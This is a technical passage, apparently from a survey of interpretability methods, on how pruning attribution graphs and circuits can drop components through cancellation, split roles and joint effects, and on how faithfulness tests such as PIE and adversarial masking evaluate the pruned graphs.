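Suppose a feature has inputs of +10, −9.5 and +0.5 and activates when its preactivation is above 0.8. The preactivation is 1.0, so the feature is active. The smallest input supplies half of this, and without it the feature would be inactive. But the absolute weights add up to 20, so this input's share is only 2.5%. If the feature has an influence of 0.1, the smallest input's edge scores 0.0025, while the other two score 0.05 and 0.0475. The edge cut therefore removes it long before the others. The inputs left in the pruned graph then add up to 0.5, which is below the activation threshold even though the feature was active.

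Whether removing the small input is a real loss depends on how the two large inputs vary. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because a later layer erases most of what an earlier one wrote, their combined contribution is about 0.5 on every prompt, and the small input determines whether the feature activates. If they vary independently, either one can change the feature far more than the small input can, and the small input's low score is correct. A reader can find the doubtful cases by dividing each feature's preactivation by the sum of its absolute input weights. Here the result is 5%, which suggests that even small edges into this feature could matter.

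Cancellation can also give a high score to a node that has no net effect. Suppose a logit receives +3 from feature S, −3 from feature G and +4 from feature H, and S is the only input to G. S has an influence of 0.30 directly and another 0.30 through G, so its total of 0.60 ranks it above H, which has 0.40. But ablating S also switches G off, which removes both the +3 and the −3 and leaves the logit at 4, while ablating H lowers it to 0. A reader may still want to see S and G, since they show the model computing something and then cancelling it, but they take up space that could go to a node with a net effect.

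Adding up signed effects avoids this false alarm but can miss important components when their positive and negative effects nearly cancel. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one component of the model took the value it has on another prompt. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The paper's remedy repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Among the three worst misses it corrected, two components had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect,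 so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain every miss.

Influence scores take the absolute value of every edge, so a node's paths cannot cancel each other in its score. Contributions can still cancel within a single edge, because its weight is the signed sum over all routes between two nodes. If a feature contributes +5 to another through one attention head and −5 through a second, the edge weight is zero. That is the correct net effect on this prompt, but it hides two routes that might not cancel on another prompt.

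### Roles split among many features

A role in the computation can disappear from the graph just because the transcoder divides it among several features. Suppose five strong features have 14% of the influence each, ten minor ones have 2% each, and the role of interest has the remaining 10%. If a single feature fills that role, it ranks sixth, brings the running total to exactly 80% and survives the default cut. If ten similar features share the role, with 1% each, they rank last. The strong features and five of the minor ones reach 80% without them, and pruning deletes all ten, although their combined influence is the same as before. (Features in a chain don't have this problem, because each gets the full influence of the path.)

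Split roles are common. In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, six features promote D as the first letter, but only one promotes A as the second. The researchers also wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Individual features became less general as the CLT grew. A larger transcoder can therefore reduce the reconstruction error while making pruning more likely to remove a whole role.

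One remedy is to group similar features before the cut, add up their influence and keep or delete each group as a whole. In the example, the group would have 10% and survive. Most automatic methods, however, group features only after some selection, or favour the strong ones:

- Patel and colleagues have a language model form the first groups from the 50 most influential features. It then assigns the rest in batches of 50, with instructions to leave weak or isolated features ungrouped.
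- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) first keeps features up to 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. In the example, this would save five of the ten split features, probably enough for a reader to notice the role.
- *ADAG* drops every neuron whose own attribution is below 0.5% of the output it explains. If 20 neurons shared a role with 0.4% each, the clustering step would never see any of them, although together they account for 8%.

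Grouping can also create new cancellations if the members of a group have opposite effects on the same target. *ADAG* often found neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. It therefore computes each pair's input similarity and effect similarity, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean. A pair with similarities of 0.9 and −0.8 gets a score of 0, whereas a simple average would give 0.05. On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% for a standard clustering method. Ameisen and colleagues likewise want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

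Merging the same component across token positions, as *DifFRACT* does with its features, carries a similar risk. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured it on the indirect-object task, in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the recipient's name, "Anna". They ranked the connections between GPT-2 Small's components by attribution, once with absolute scores and once with signed scores that could cancel across positions. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same method ran on different subsets of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that signed addition across positions cancelled 7% to 13% of the absolute attribution in five models. The total loss is moderate, but it can change which connections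 rank highest.

Adding up a connection's scores across positions can favour weak connections that recur. A connection that scores 15 at each of ten positions totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by their largest score at any position instead of the sum, 17.5% of the connections in the top 1% changed. Their method scores each connection separately at each position. Because prompts differ in length, it first divides them into labelled spans, such as the subject, and adds up scores only within a span. The resulting circuits were smaller for a given match with the model's behaviour. Narrow groups therefore seem safer than merging all components that share a name.

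Even if the features aren't grouped, a reader can check a suspected gap by searching the full graph for features with the missing role and adding up their influence. The sum is a fair measure of their combined influence only if these features work in parallel.

### Parts that only work together

An influence cut can remove a small input that a feature needs in combination with others. A feature with a threshold of 5 might receive 4.8 from one source and 0.4 from another. Neither input is enough to activate it alone, but the second gets just under 8% of the credit, because influence is divided according to the size of each input and not whether the feature could have activated without it.

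The best-known case comes from the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy a name from the sentence to the output. S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the subject ("Tom" in the example), largely by changing where the name movers attend. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that attribution patching failed to recover all of the S-inhibition heads when removing about 94% of the model's connections, because the heads' individual scores were too low.

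A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a name mover would divide its attention equally between the two names without S-inhibition, and four S-inhibition heads each lower the subject's attention score by 2. With all four active, 99.97% of the attention goes to the right name. Removing one head lowers this by about 0.2 percentage points, to 99.75%. Removing all four lowers it to 50%. A gradient gives an even smaller estimate of a single head's effect, about 0.07 points, because the attention function is almost flat when one name already gets nearly all the attention.

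Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a larger open model. They corrected for the flat region by recalculating the attention weights directly for each change to an attention head's inputs. In the example, this correction would raise the estimate from 0.07 to 0.2 points but still miss the group's 50-point effect.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) is broadly consistent with this account. On the same task, the scores of connections from S-inhibition heads centred on zero, while the scores of connections from name movers were mostly negative, meaning that removing those connections harmed the answer. But scores that centre on zero can include large positive and negative values, so this result alone doesn't show that every S-inhibition connection scored near zero.

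The solution of Gu and colleagues is to make a loose first cut and then choose the remaining connections together. Attribution patching first removes only the connections with very low scores. A second step, edge pruning, gives every surviving connection a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks so that the reduced model's output stays close to the original while most of the masks go to zero. Because all the masks are trained at once, the method can learn that several weak connections are worth keeping as a set. It retained the four S-inhibition heads that the researchers looked for. The results at about 94% sparsity were:

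| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching only | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Learned masks only | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Loose cut, then learned masks | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that learned masks bring, in a little over half the time, but it is still roughly 400 times slower than attribution patching alone. The experiment covered one task and one small model. Gu and colleagues had also not yet optimised the threshold for the first cut, which determines the connections the masks can choose from.

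Extra computation can also be limited to the doubtful scores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags components whose linear estimates look unreliable and adds a second-order correction only for those. At one setting, it flagged 7% of the components in Pythia-410M and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and reduced the median error by 10% and 30%, respectively. More accurate scores for single components may still miss a group like the S-inhibition heads, because the true effect of removing any one of them is small.

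These results concern whole attention heads and a different score, so they are only indirect evidence about influence cuts in attribution graphs. But influence also rates nodes individually, so a looser first cut followed by a joint selection would make sense there too, such as Chen and colleagues' selection of features, which takes interactions into account. Kramár and colleagues used a safeguard that needs less computation. They patched random subsets of the low-scoring components together and used the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects they had missed. Running the same test on the features that pruning deletes could reveal groups that matter only together.

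### Which output the scores explain

Changing the output that the scores refer to can change which features survive. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits for basketball, football and other sports. Another starts at the athlete's name and leads to features that raise basketball and lower football. With invented weights, the choice of target changes the scores as follows:

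| Feature | Effect on "basketball" | Effect on "football" | Share if the target is "basketball" | Share if the target is the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say a sport | +6 | +6 | 75% | 0% |
| Basketball | +2 | −1 | 25% | 100% |

When the target is the top token, a node threshold of 0.75 keeps only the feature for saying a sport, which supports every plausible answer. When the target is the difference between the basketball and football logits, only the basketball feature remains. The second graph explains why the model chose basketball over football but not why it named a sport at all, so a complete explanation requires both graphs.

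The sum of several candidates' logits can be an especially poor target for explaining why a model chose one of them. By default, *ADAG* selects neurons by their effect on the sum of the five highest logits. If a neuron raises one of these logits by 3 and lowers another by 3, its total effect is zero, so the cut removes it even though it may determine which of the two candidates ranks higher.

To explain errors on standard benchmarks, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses as its target the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative must bring the model back to a correct answer. The difference must also be greater than 1, so the model gives the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Only 17% to 41% of the failures in the four benchmarks met these conditions, so the results may not represent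 errors in general.

For each pair of layers, the method sorts the edges between hidden states by absolute size and keeps the largest until they make up 85% of the pair's total. A single cutoff for the whole graph would favour late layers because attribution values grow with depth. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average value at the final token rises from 0.66 at the embedding to 18.85 at the last layer. Suppose an early pair of layers has edges of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, and a late pair has edges of 12, 4.5 and 1.5. A fixed cutoff of 1 would delete all the early edges and keep all the late ones, while the 85% rule keeps the two largest from each pair. Standard influence scores need this correction less because they are based on shares.

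The per-layer rule also keeps edges in parts of the graph that have little to do with the error, so the method then extracts the subgraph connected to the output. If the first cut mistakenly included the only edge linking a branch to the output in the discarded 15%, this step removes the whole branch, however strong the connections inside it.

In one case, the model should have continued with an opening double bracket but wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. In the graph contrasting the two tokens, support for the bracket roughly doubled at layer 16, from 6.7 to 14.0, and overtook support for "First". Several later layers then added enough support for "First" to put it back ahead. A graph for "First" alone might not have shown that the model had come close to the right answer.

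The result depends somewhat on the alternative. When *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. A better target also can't make up for nodes that are too coarse. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained, including one in which the model wrote a wrong digit while calculating a power of 1.0175. The paper attributes this to using whole hidden states as nodes. Each node's value is a signed sum over all the dimensions of its state, so large opposing contributions can cancel. The method then drops the node if its sum is below 0.01.

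### What the full graph never contained

Looking at the unpruned graph quickly shows whether pruning caused a gap. Even the unpruned graph omits whatever is hidden in the error nodes, and because of how it is built, it also omits how attention patterns form and any features that other features have suppressed to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with attention using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". They found the same gap in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features that follow the letter B in the list of options, but not how it determined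 that this option was correct. With further work, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

A raw graph can include a feature but omit its main effect. Suppose a word contributes 10 times its attention weight to a logit, and a feature raises that weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The graph gives the word an edge of +9. The feature gets no edge for raising the weight, although the word would contribute only 1 without it. If the feature does nothing else, its influence is zero and pruning deletes it. Turning pruning off restores the node, but its effect on the attention weight is still missing. The S-inhibition heads work in much this way, so a standard attribution graph would omit much of their role even without pruning.

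Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. This would make graphs much larger, since 1,000 features at each position form a million pairs.

Suppressed features are missing because the graph includes only active ones. In their work on hallucinations, the researchers found "can't answer" features that stay off when the model recognises a name. Suppose such a feature gets +4 from inputs that are present by default and −6 from a feature for a known person. Its preactivation is −2 and its activation is zero, so it has no node, even though its inactivity may be why the model answers. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair.

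A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. *DifFRACT* can also build a graph that explains such a feature, because it traces the preactivation, which still has a value when the activation is zero. Finding the right feature among tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. In the example, ablating the feature for the known person would raise the "can't answer" feature's preactivation to +4, so the search would find it. But if two features each contributed −6, ablating either one would leave the preactivation at −2, and the search would miss the "can't answer" feature.

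## Tests of whether the kept features reproduce the behaviour

To check whether the model needed the features that pruning discarded, researchers replace those features' values, leave the kept features at their normal values, and compare the output with the original model's. If the outputs are close, the kept features are sufficient for the behaviour, at least under that replacement. This keep-only test covers the whole selection at once, whereas the 20-prompt validation of the influence score removed one feature at a time.

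### Comparing the outputs

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the original model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the reduced model gives it $q_i$, then

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reduced model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. When the original model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.22 means the reduced model gives that token 80%, and a divergence of 1.22 means it gives 30%.

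Faithfulness covers only the choice between two tokens, usually the right answer and a tempting wrong one. It is the share of the logit difference $\mathcal{L}$ between them that the kept features recover:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the kept features, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. If their logit differences are 4, 2.5 and 1, respectively, faithfulness is (2.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.5.

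Faithfulness and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose the logits for "Anna", "Tom" and "them" are 10, 6 and 5 in the original model and 5, 1 and 8 in the reduced one. "Anna" leads "Tom" by 4 in both, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, but the reduced model would output "them" and the KL divergence is about 3. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, when the right answer has a larger lead in the reduced model than in the original. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found a median well above 1 for one version of a well-known circuit for the indirect-object task. An average close to 1 may therefore combine prompts at 0.3 with others at 1.7.

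The reverse test replaces the kept parts and leaves everything else alone, to see whether the model needs them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula above for both tests, so a perfect circuit scores 1 when it is all that remains and 0 when it is all that is missing. (It calls the second result "completeness", which has nothing to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

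Disrupting a behaviour can take far fewer edges than reproducing it. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing just the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models studied, although the circuits that were sufficient on their own were often large and spread out. A small set of edges can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to reproduce it.

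Both tests need a comparison with random selections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to pass because a few randomly chosen edges will rarely connect the prompt to the output.

### What takes the place of the discarded parts

During the test, researchers still have to give each discarded feature a value. They may use zero, the feature's average over many texts, or its value on another prompt, and this choice can change the score substantially.

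Suppose a model's logit for "her" is 4 higher than its logit for "the" after "The princess lost". A feature for female nouns and a feature for verbs such as "lost" each contribute +2 to this difference. Pruning keeps only the noun feature. On average text, the verb feature contributes +0.5 and the noun feature almost nothing. On the contrasting prompt "The prince lost", the verb feature still contributes +2 and the noun feature nothing.

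| Replacement value | Logit difference, all replaced | Logit difference, noun feature kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Average over texts | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| Value on "The prince lost" | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a graph with a single feature gets a perfect score because the discarded verb feature still contributes to the prediction. That is acceptable if the question is why the model reacts differently to a princess and a prince, but it would be misleading as evidence that one feature explains the whole prediction.

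*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces the values of discarded nodes with averages, but acknowledges the objections that this can put a model into a state it never normally reaches, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model relies on. Early experiments in the study tried a stricter rule, under which the model had to tolerate any value that a discarded node takes on the pretraining data, but this was much harder to satisfy.

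Values from another prompt don't always move the score in the same direction either. They raise it in the example, but in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* they gave systematically lower faithfulness than averages did, and the scores based on averages rose with the number of texts averaged. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) responds to this by measuring the same set of attention heads under removal and under two directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit is right for all three interventions.

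A test of a pruned attribution graph can replace either nodes or edges. Replacing only the pruned nodes leaves all the connections between the kept nodes intact, including those that edge pruning removed. Testing edges is closer to what the graph depicts, but it is harder because each feature must receive normal input from some sources and replaced input from others.

The other decision is whether to include the error nodes. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studies with transcoders, left out the error terms and generated 512 images. Compared in the model's internal image format, these had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals (1 means exactly the same direction). When it restored the error terms and the other recorded values for one generation step at a time, the average was at least 0.985. A keep-only test without error terms can therefore fail even if pruning has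 discarded nothing, but including them means that part of the match comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

### PIE: keeping 50 to 800 features

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on transcoder features. Their pipeline, PIE ("Prune, Interpret, Evaluate"), selects features first and then has a language model describe only those. They ran it on publicly available CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using the indirect-object task, with 2,000 prompts, and the doc-string task, in which the model has to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the right argument.

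PIE scores features by comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For feature $f$ at token position $t$, the score is

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes at layer $s$. The gradient $\nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change at that layer. Suppose a feature's activation differs by 2 and it writes to two layers, where each unit of activation changes the logit difference by +0.3 at the first and −0.1 at the second. Its score is 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. PIE then keeps the $K$ features with the largest absolute scores. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if it contributes a lot to the answer.

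The results on the indirect-object task, using the best version of the method, were:

| Features kept | KL, Llama | Faithfulness, Llama | KL, Gemma | Faithfulness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

These figures are lower than one might expect for such a simple task. Fifty features, more than most hand-made diagrams contain, recover about a third of the model's preference for the right name. In Llama, recovering three quarters of it takes 800 features, or 19% of the 4,188 active on an average prompt. In a preliminary run with 100 features, the "prediction-change rate" was 0.446, which presumably means that the reduced model's top token differed from the original's on 45% of prompts. Faithfulness in Gemma also varied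 widely between prompts. With 800 features, its standard deviation was 0.52, so many prompts must have scored above 1.

On the doc-string task, the divergence fell from 0.74 with 50 features to 0.14 with 800 in Llama, and from 0.40 to 0.12 in Gemma. Gemma's 0.40 was only slightly better than the 0.43 from a much cruder method, choosing the 50 most active features. The tables don't include the divergence with no features kept, so keeping 50 features may have reduced it very little here.

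The ranking method matters most when few features are kept. With 50 features, a method that passes relevance backwards by fixed rules instead of gradients had a faithfulness of 0.15 in Llama, half that of the best PIE version. With 400, the two were nearly equal. Ranking by activation remained worse throughout, and 800 features chosen this way matched the original about as well as 200 chosen by gradient.

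### Rescuing features near the cut

The best version of PIE reconsiders features just below the cut, in case they work well with features above it. For two features $a$ and $b$, Chen and colleagues define synergy as

$$\text{Syn}(a,b) = \mathcal{M}(\{a,b\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{a\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{b\})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is how much of the model's behaviour a set of features recovers. If one feature recovers 0.02 alone, another recovers 0.10 and both together recover 0.20, their synergy is 0.08.

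The method first sets aside a core of clearly important features. For each feature near the cutoff, it samples eight partners from the core, takes the median of the eight synergies and divides it by the partners' median individual effect. It then rescales the feature's ordinary score by the typical score in the core and adds three times the synergy value. Negative synergy values count as zero, so overlapping with other features doesn't lower a feature's score. A feature with a rescaled score of 0.27 and a synergy value of 0.02 would score 0.33 and rank above one with 0.30 and no synergy.

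One feature rescued this way is in Llama's first layer and responds to tokens that begin with J, such as "J", "Java" and "Jacob". Its gradient score fell slightly below the cut. It had a positive synergy of about 0.156 with a feature in a later layer that detects given names, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the initial letter to strengthen its recognition of a name. Its synergy with a feature specifically for "Jacob" was −0.375, a sign that the two carry overlapping information. The conclusion about the initial letter is plausible, but positive synergy shows only that two features have more effect on the output together. The J feature and the name feature could also act in parallel and combine at a later threshold, so one would have to check whether removing the first weakens the second.

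Reranking lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama with 50 features, and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. With 100 features the gain was 0.01 in both models, and with 200 it had vanished. (The text of the paper gives 0.30 as the faithfulness in Llama without reranking at 50 features, but the tables have 0.27 without and 0.30 with it.)

Because all partners come from the core, the procedure can't rescue two features below the cut based on their joint effect, even if that effect is essential and neither feature is useful alone. The median also misses synergy with only a minority of partners. For example, a feature that strongly supports three of its eight sampled partners and has no effect on the other five gets a synergy value of zero.

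A small set can also lose structure while its scores barely change. In one prompt, Arthur and Ruby have an argument, and the model must name the person Ruby speaks to afterwards. One feature in Llama marks the "and" that joins the two names. PIE kept this feature with a budget of 100 but dropped it with a budget of 50, with or without reranking. With reranking, the smaller budget raised the divergence by only 0.10 on average, but the graph for this prompt would no longer show that the model had detected a pair of names.

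Chen and colleagues also had language models describe the kept features and then rated the descriptions. "Purity" measures how well a description separates texts that strongly activate a feature from those that do not. On the doc-string task in Llama, purity was 0.58 with 50 features per prompt and 0.40 with 100. Keeping more features improves the match with the model, but the added features are harder to describe.

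### Features with no effect of their own

One of PIE's comparison methods was to ablate each active feature separately and keep those with the largest effects. On an average prompt, only about 255 of Llama's 4,188 active features and 185 of Gemma's 5,190 had any measurable effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other features can make up for the loss of one. Rounding may also have turned some tiny effects into zeros.

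Hundreds of features that look irrelevant when ablated one at a time are important together. In Llama, keeping 400 features chosen by single ablation, which included nearly all those with a measurable effect plus a random selection of the rest, gave a divergence of 1.19. Keeping 400 chosen by gradient gave 0.53, and keeping 800 gave 0.22. At least 545 of those 800 must have had no effect of their own on an average prompt. These results are the strongest available reason to distrust single ablations as a check on what pruning has removed. Single ablations are also slow, taking about 200 hours to rank features for 2,000 prompts, compared with 24 by gradient.

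Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a comparison with random selection. It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match PIE's top 100. The paper treats this 40-fold gap as evidence that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant. In Llama, however, 4,000 features are 96% of the active ones, so a random set of that size would contain about 764 of PIE's top 800. Those 800 alone had a divergence of 0.22, far better than the 1.13 of the top 100. If the remaining features were irrelevant, the random set should also have come close to 0.22. Perhaps some of those features push the output away from the right answer, or the missing 4% matter more than their number suggests. Either way, the comparison shows that PIE's ranking is much better than chance, but not that most features can be ignored.

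### What carries over to influence pruning

Unlike the standard method's influence score, PIE's score depends on a second prompt, keeps the signs of a feature's effects until the final ranking, and uses gradients instead of shares of input. PIE also keeps a fixed number of features and does not prune edges. Chen and colleagues did not include the influence score in their comparison, so nobody knows whether it would have done better or worse.

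The large joint effect of individually ineffective features doesn't depend on how the features were ranked. It comes from the model and its transcoder, so it will affect any method that discards thousands of features at once. Small sets would probably score low under other rankings too, because these low scores come from the best of five ranking methods. If influence ranks features about as well as PIE does, a hand-made diagram with 34 features would recover less than a third of the logit difference on a task like this one.

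Default pruning probably reproduces the behaviour better, since it tends to keep more features. Patel and colleagues' pruned Gemma-2-2B graphs had around 585 features. PIE's results for the same model at 400 and 800 features suggest a faithfulness between 0.74 and 0.90 at that size, but this is a guess because the transcoders, prompts and ranking all differ.

### Pruning against an adversary

A good score on a keep-only test can be misleading if the researcher chose the parts to do well on that test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs chosen with and without a much stricter way of replacing the discarded parts, in which an optimiser sets them to the most damaging values it can find.

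The nodes of these graphs are pieces of weight matrices, not transcoder features. The researchers split each matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple "subcomponents", each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents overall and an average of 205 at any one token. Since the method also splits the attention matrices, its graphs can show how attention patterns form, which standard attribution graphs leave out.

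To find the subcomponents behind one prediction, the program gives each an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is also between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. If its importance is 0, the mask equals $r$ and can have any value from fully off to fully on. Ordinary pruning sets every $r$ to zero, so that unimportant subcomponents are simply off. Adversarial pruning works as follows:

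1. Start with the subcomponents that a separately trained network rates as important anywhere on the prompt.
2. Choose a value of $r$ for each and run the model with the resulting masks.
3. Measure the loss, which is higher the less probability the masked model gives to the token under study.
4. Change each $r$ in the direction that increases the loss, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. Do this four times.
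5. Adjust the importances to reduce the loss, both for these worst-case masks and for random ones, while a penalty pushes every importance towards zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times, then keep the subcomponents whose importance is still above zero.

Suppose a kept part contributes +3 to a logit and two discarded parts contribute +2 and −2. Switching off both discarded parts leaves the logit at 3 because their contributions cancel, so they appear not to matter. The optimiser will instead switch off only the +2 part, which lowers the logit to 1. The graph has to include both parts to pass the test.

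The two methods gave graphs of very different sizes:

| Prompt | Predicted token | Probability in the model | Nodes, ordinary pruning | Nodes, adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" | "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| An open angle bracket, then "u , v" | Closing bracket | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The small graphs are easy to read. For "The princess lost", three or four subcomponents carry the subject's female gender to the last token, and the others connect the verb "lost" with a pronoun. Run on its own, this graph gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with the full model's 0.586. With adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005, while the 150-node graph still gives 0.443. A 14-node graph chosen with random masks also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test, so random masks were not a sufficient safeguard.

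Bushnaq and colleagues see a further sign of unfaithfulness in the small graphs often doing the task better than the model. They attribute this to the graphs omitting pathways in the model that favour other words, which would otherwise compete with the correct one. This is convincing for the small graphs, but the 150-node graph exceeds the model by even more. With its discarded parts switched off, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with the model's 0.586. The training objective encourages this because it rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model. The small graphs' collapse under adversarial masks is therefore better evidence against them than their high scores.

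The difference in size is also partly due to the settings. The penalty on importance was 11 times as strong in ordinary pruning as in adversarial pruning for the princess prompt, and 20 times as strong for the prince prompt. The bracket prompt is a fairer comparison because its penalties differed only by a factor of two, and its graphs still had 14 and 158 nodes.

The bracket prompt is also the clearest case of an ordinary test giving the wrong result. When the researchers removed a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer from the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same group from the 158-node graph with the discarded parts turned off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the group had no role. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

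The small graphs are incomplete, but the subcomponents they keep are part of what the full model uses to make its prediction. The six subcomponents for the princess prompt correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the 150-node graph, and removing one of these subcomponents from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". When the researchers ran the princess prompt on only the six subcomponents from the prince graph, the output was also "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

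How strong the optimiser should be is an open question. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each add +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, in equal numbers. Together they add nothing, but an optimiser that switches off only the positive ones lowers the logit by 5. To withstand this, a graph would need hundreds of nodes that play no real part in the computation. More optimisation steps also make the full decomposition diverge further from the original model. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The graphs in the table had to withstand only four steps, and might have been larger if the search had been longer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest demanding only as much robustness as the intended use requires.

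They expect ordinary masking to mislead wherever researchers use it to choose a subgraph. That would include the trained masks of Gu and colleagues. Influence pruning is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't adjust its selection to improve the output. It also ignores signs, so it can keep strong suppressing features that a search for high scores would drop. But if the features it deletes happen to cancel each other on a prompt, a test that keeps only the selected features and sets the rest to zero would miss this too.

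### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows that the kept parts can produce the output under one kind of replacement, but not that the model produces it in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, a decomposition that has a separate component for every input, each tuned to give exactly the right output. Each component would pass an ordinary keep-only test perfectly, but together they would be a list of inputs and answers. Transcoder features are less arbitrary because they have to reproduce MLP outputs over a large body of text, though a good score on a single prompt is still weak evidence about mechanism.

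Sets of different sizes can also qualify as the circuit, depending on the test. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied single neurons and attention channels in a small model of the GPT-2 design. Eight of these components were typically enough to produce the predicted token when he set all others at that position to zero, while eight random ones never were in 115 predictions. But he had to remove 13 to change the full model's answer, and it took 53 to account for 90% of the prediction. The zeroing test is also lenient, because everything at earlier positions keeps working normally and the eight remaining components can draw on it through attention.

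### The missing test at the default thresholds

No published study appears to have run a model on only what remains after pruning at 0.8 and 0.98. *DifFRACT* uses these thresholds but ablates features one at a time. *Cross-Layer TopK* evaluates its graphs by replacement and completeness, which are calculated from the edge weights alone. Parekh's patching test intervened on groups of nodes, but these were nodes that survived several different cuts.

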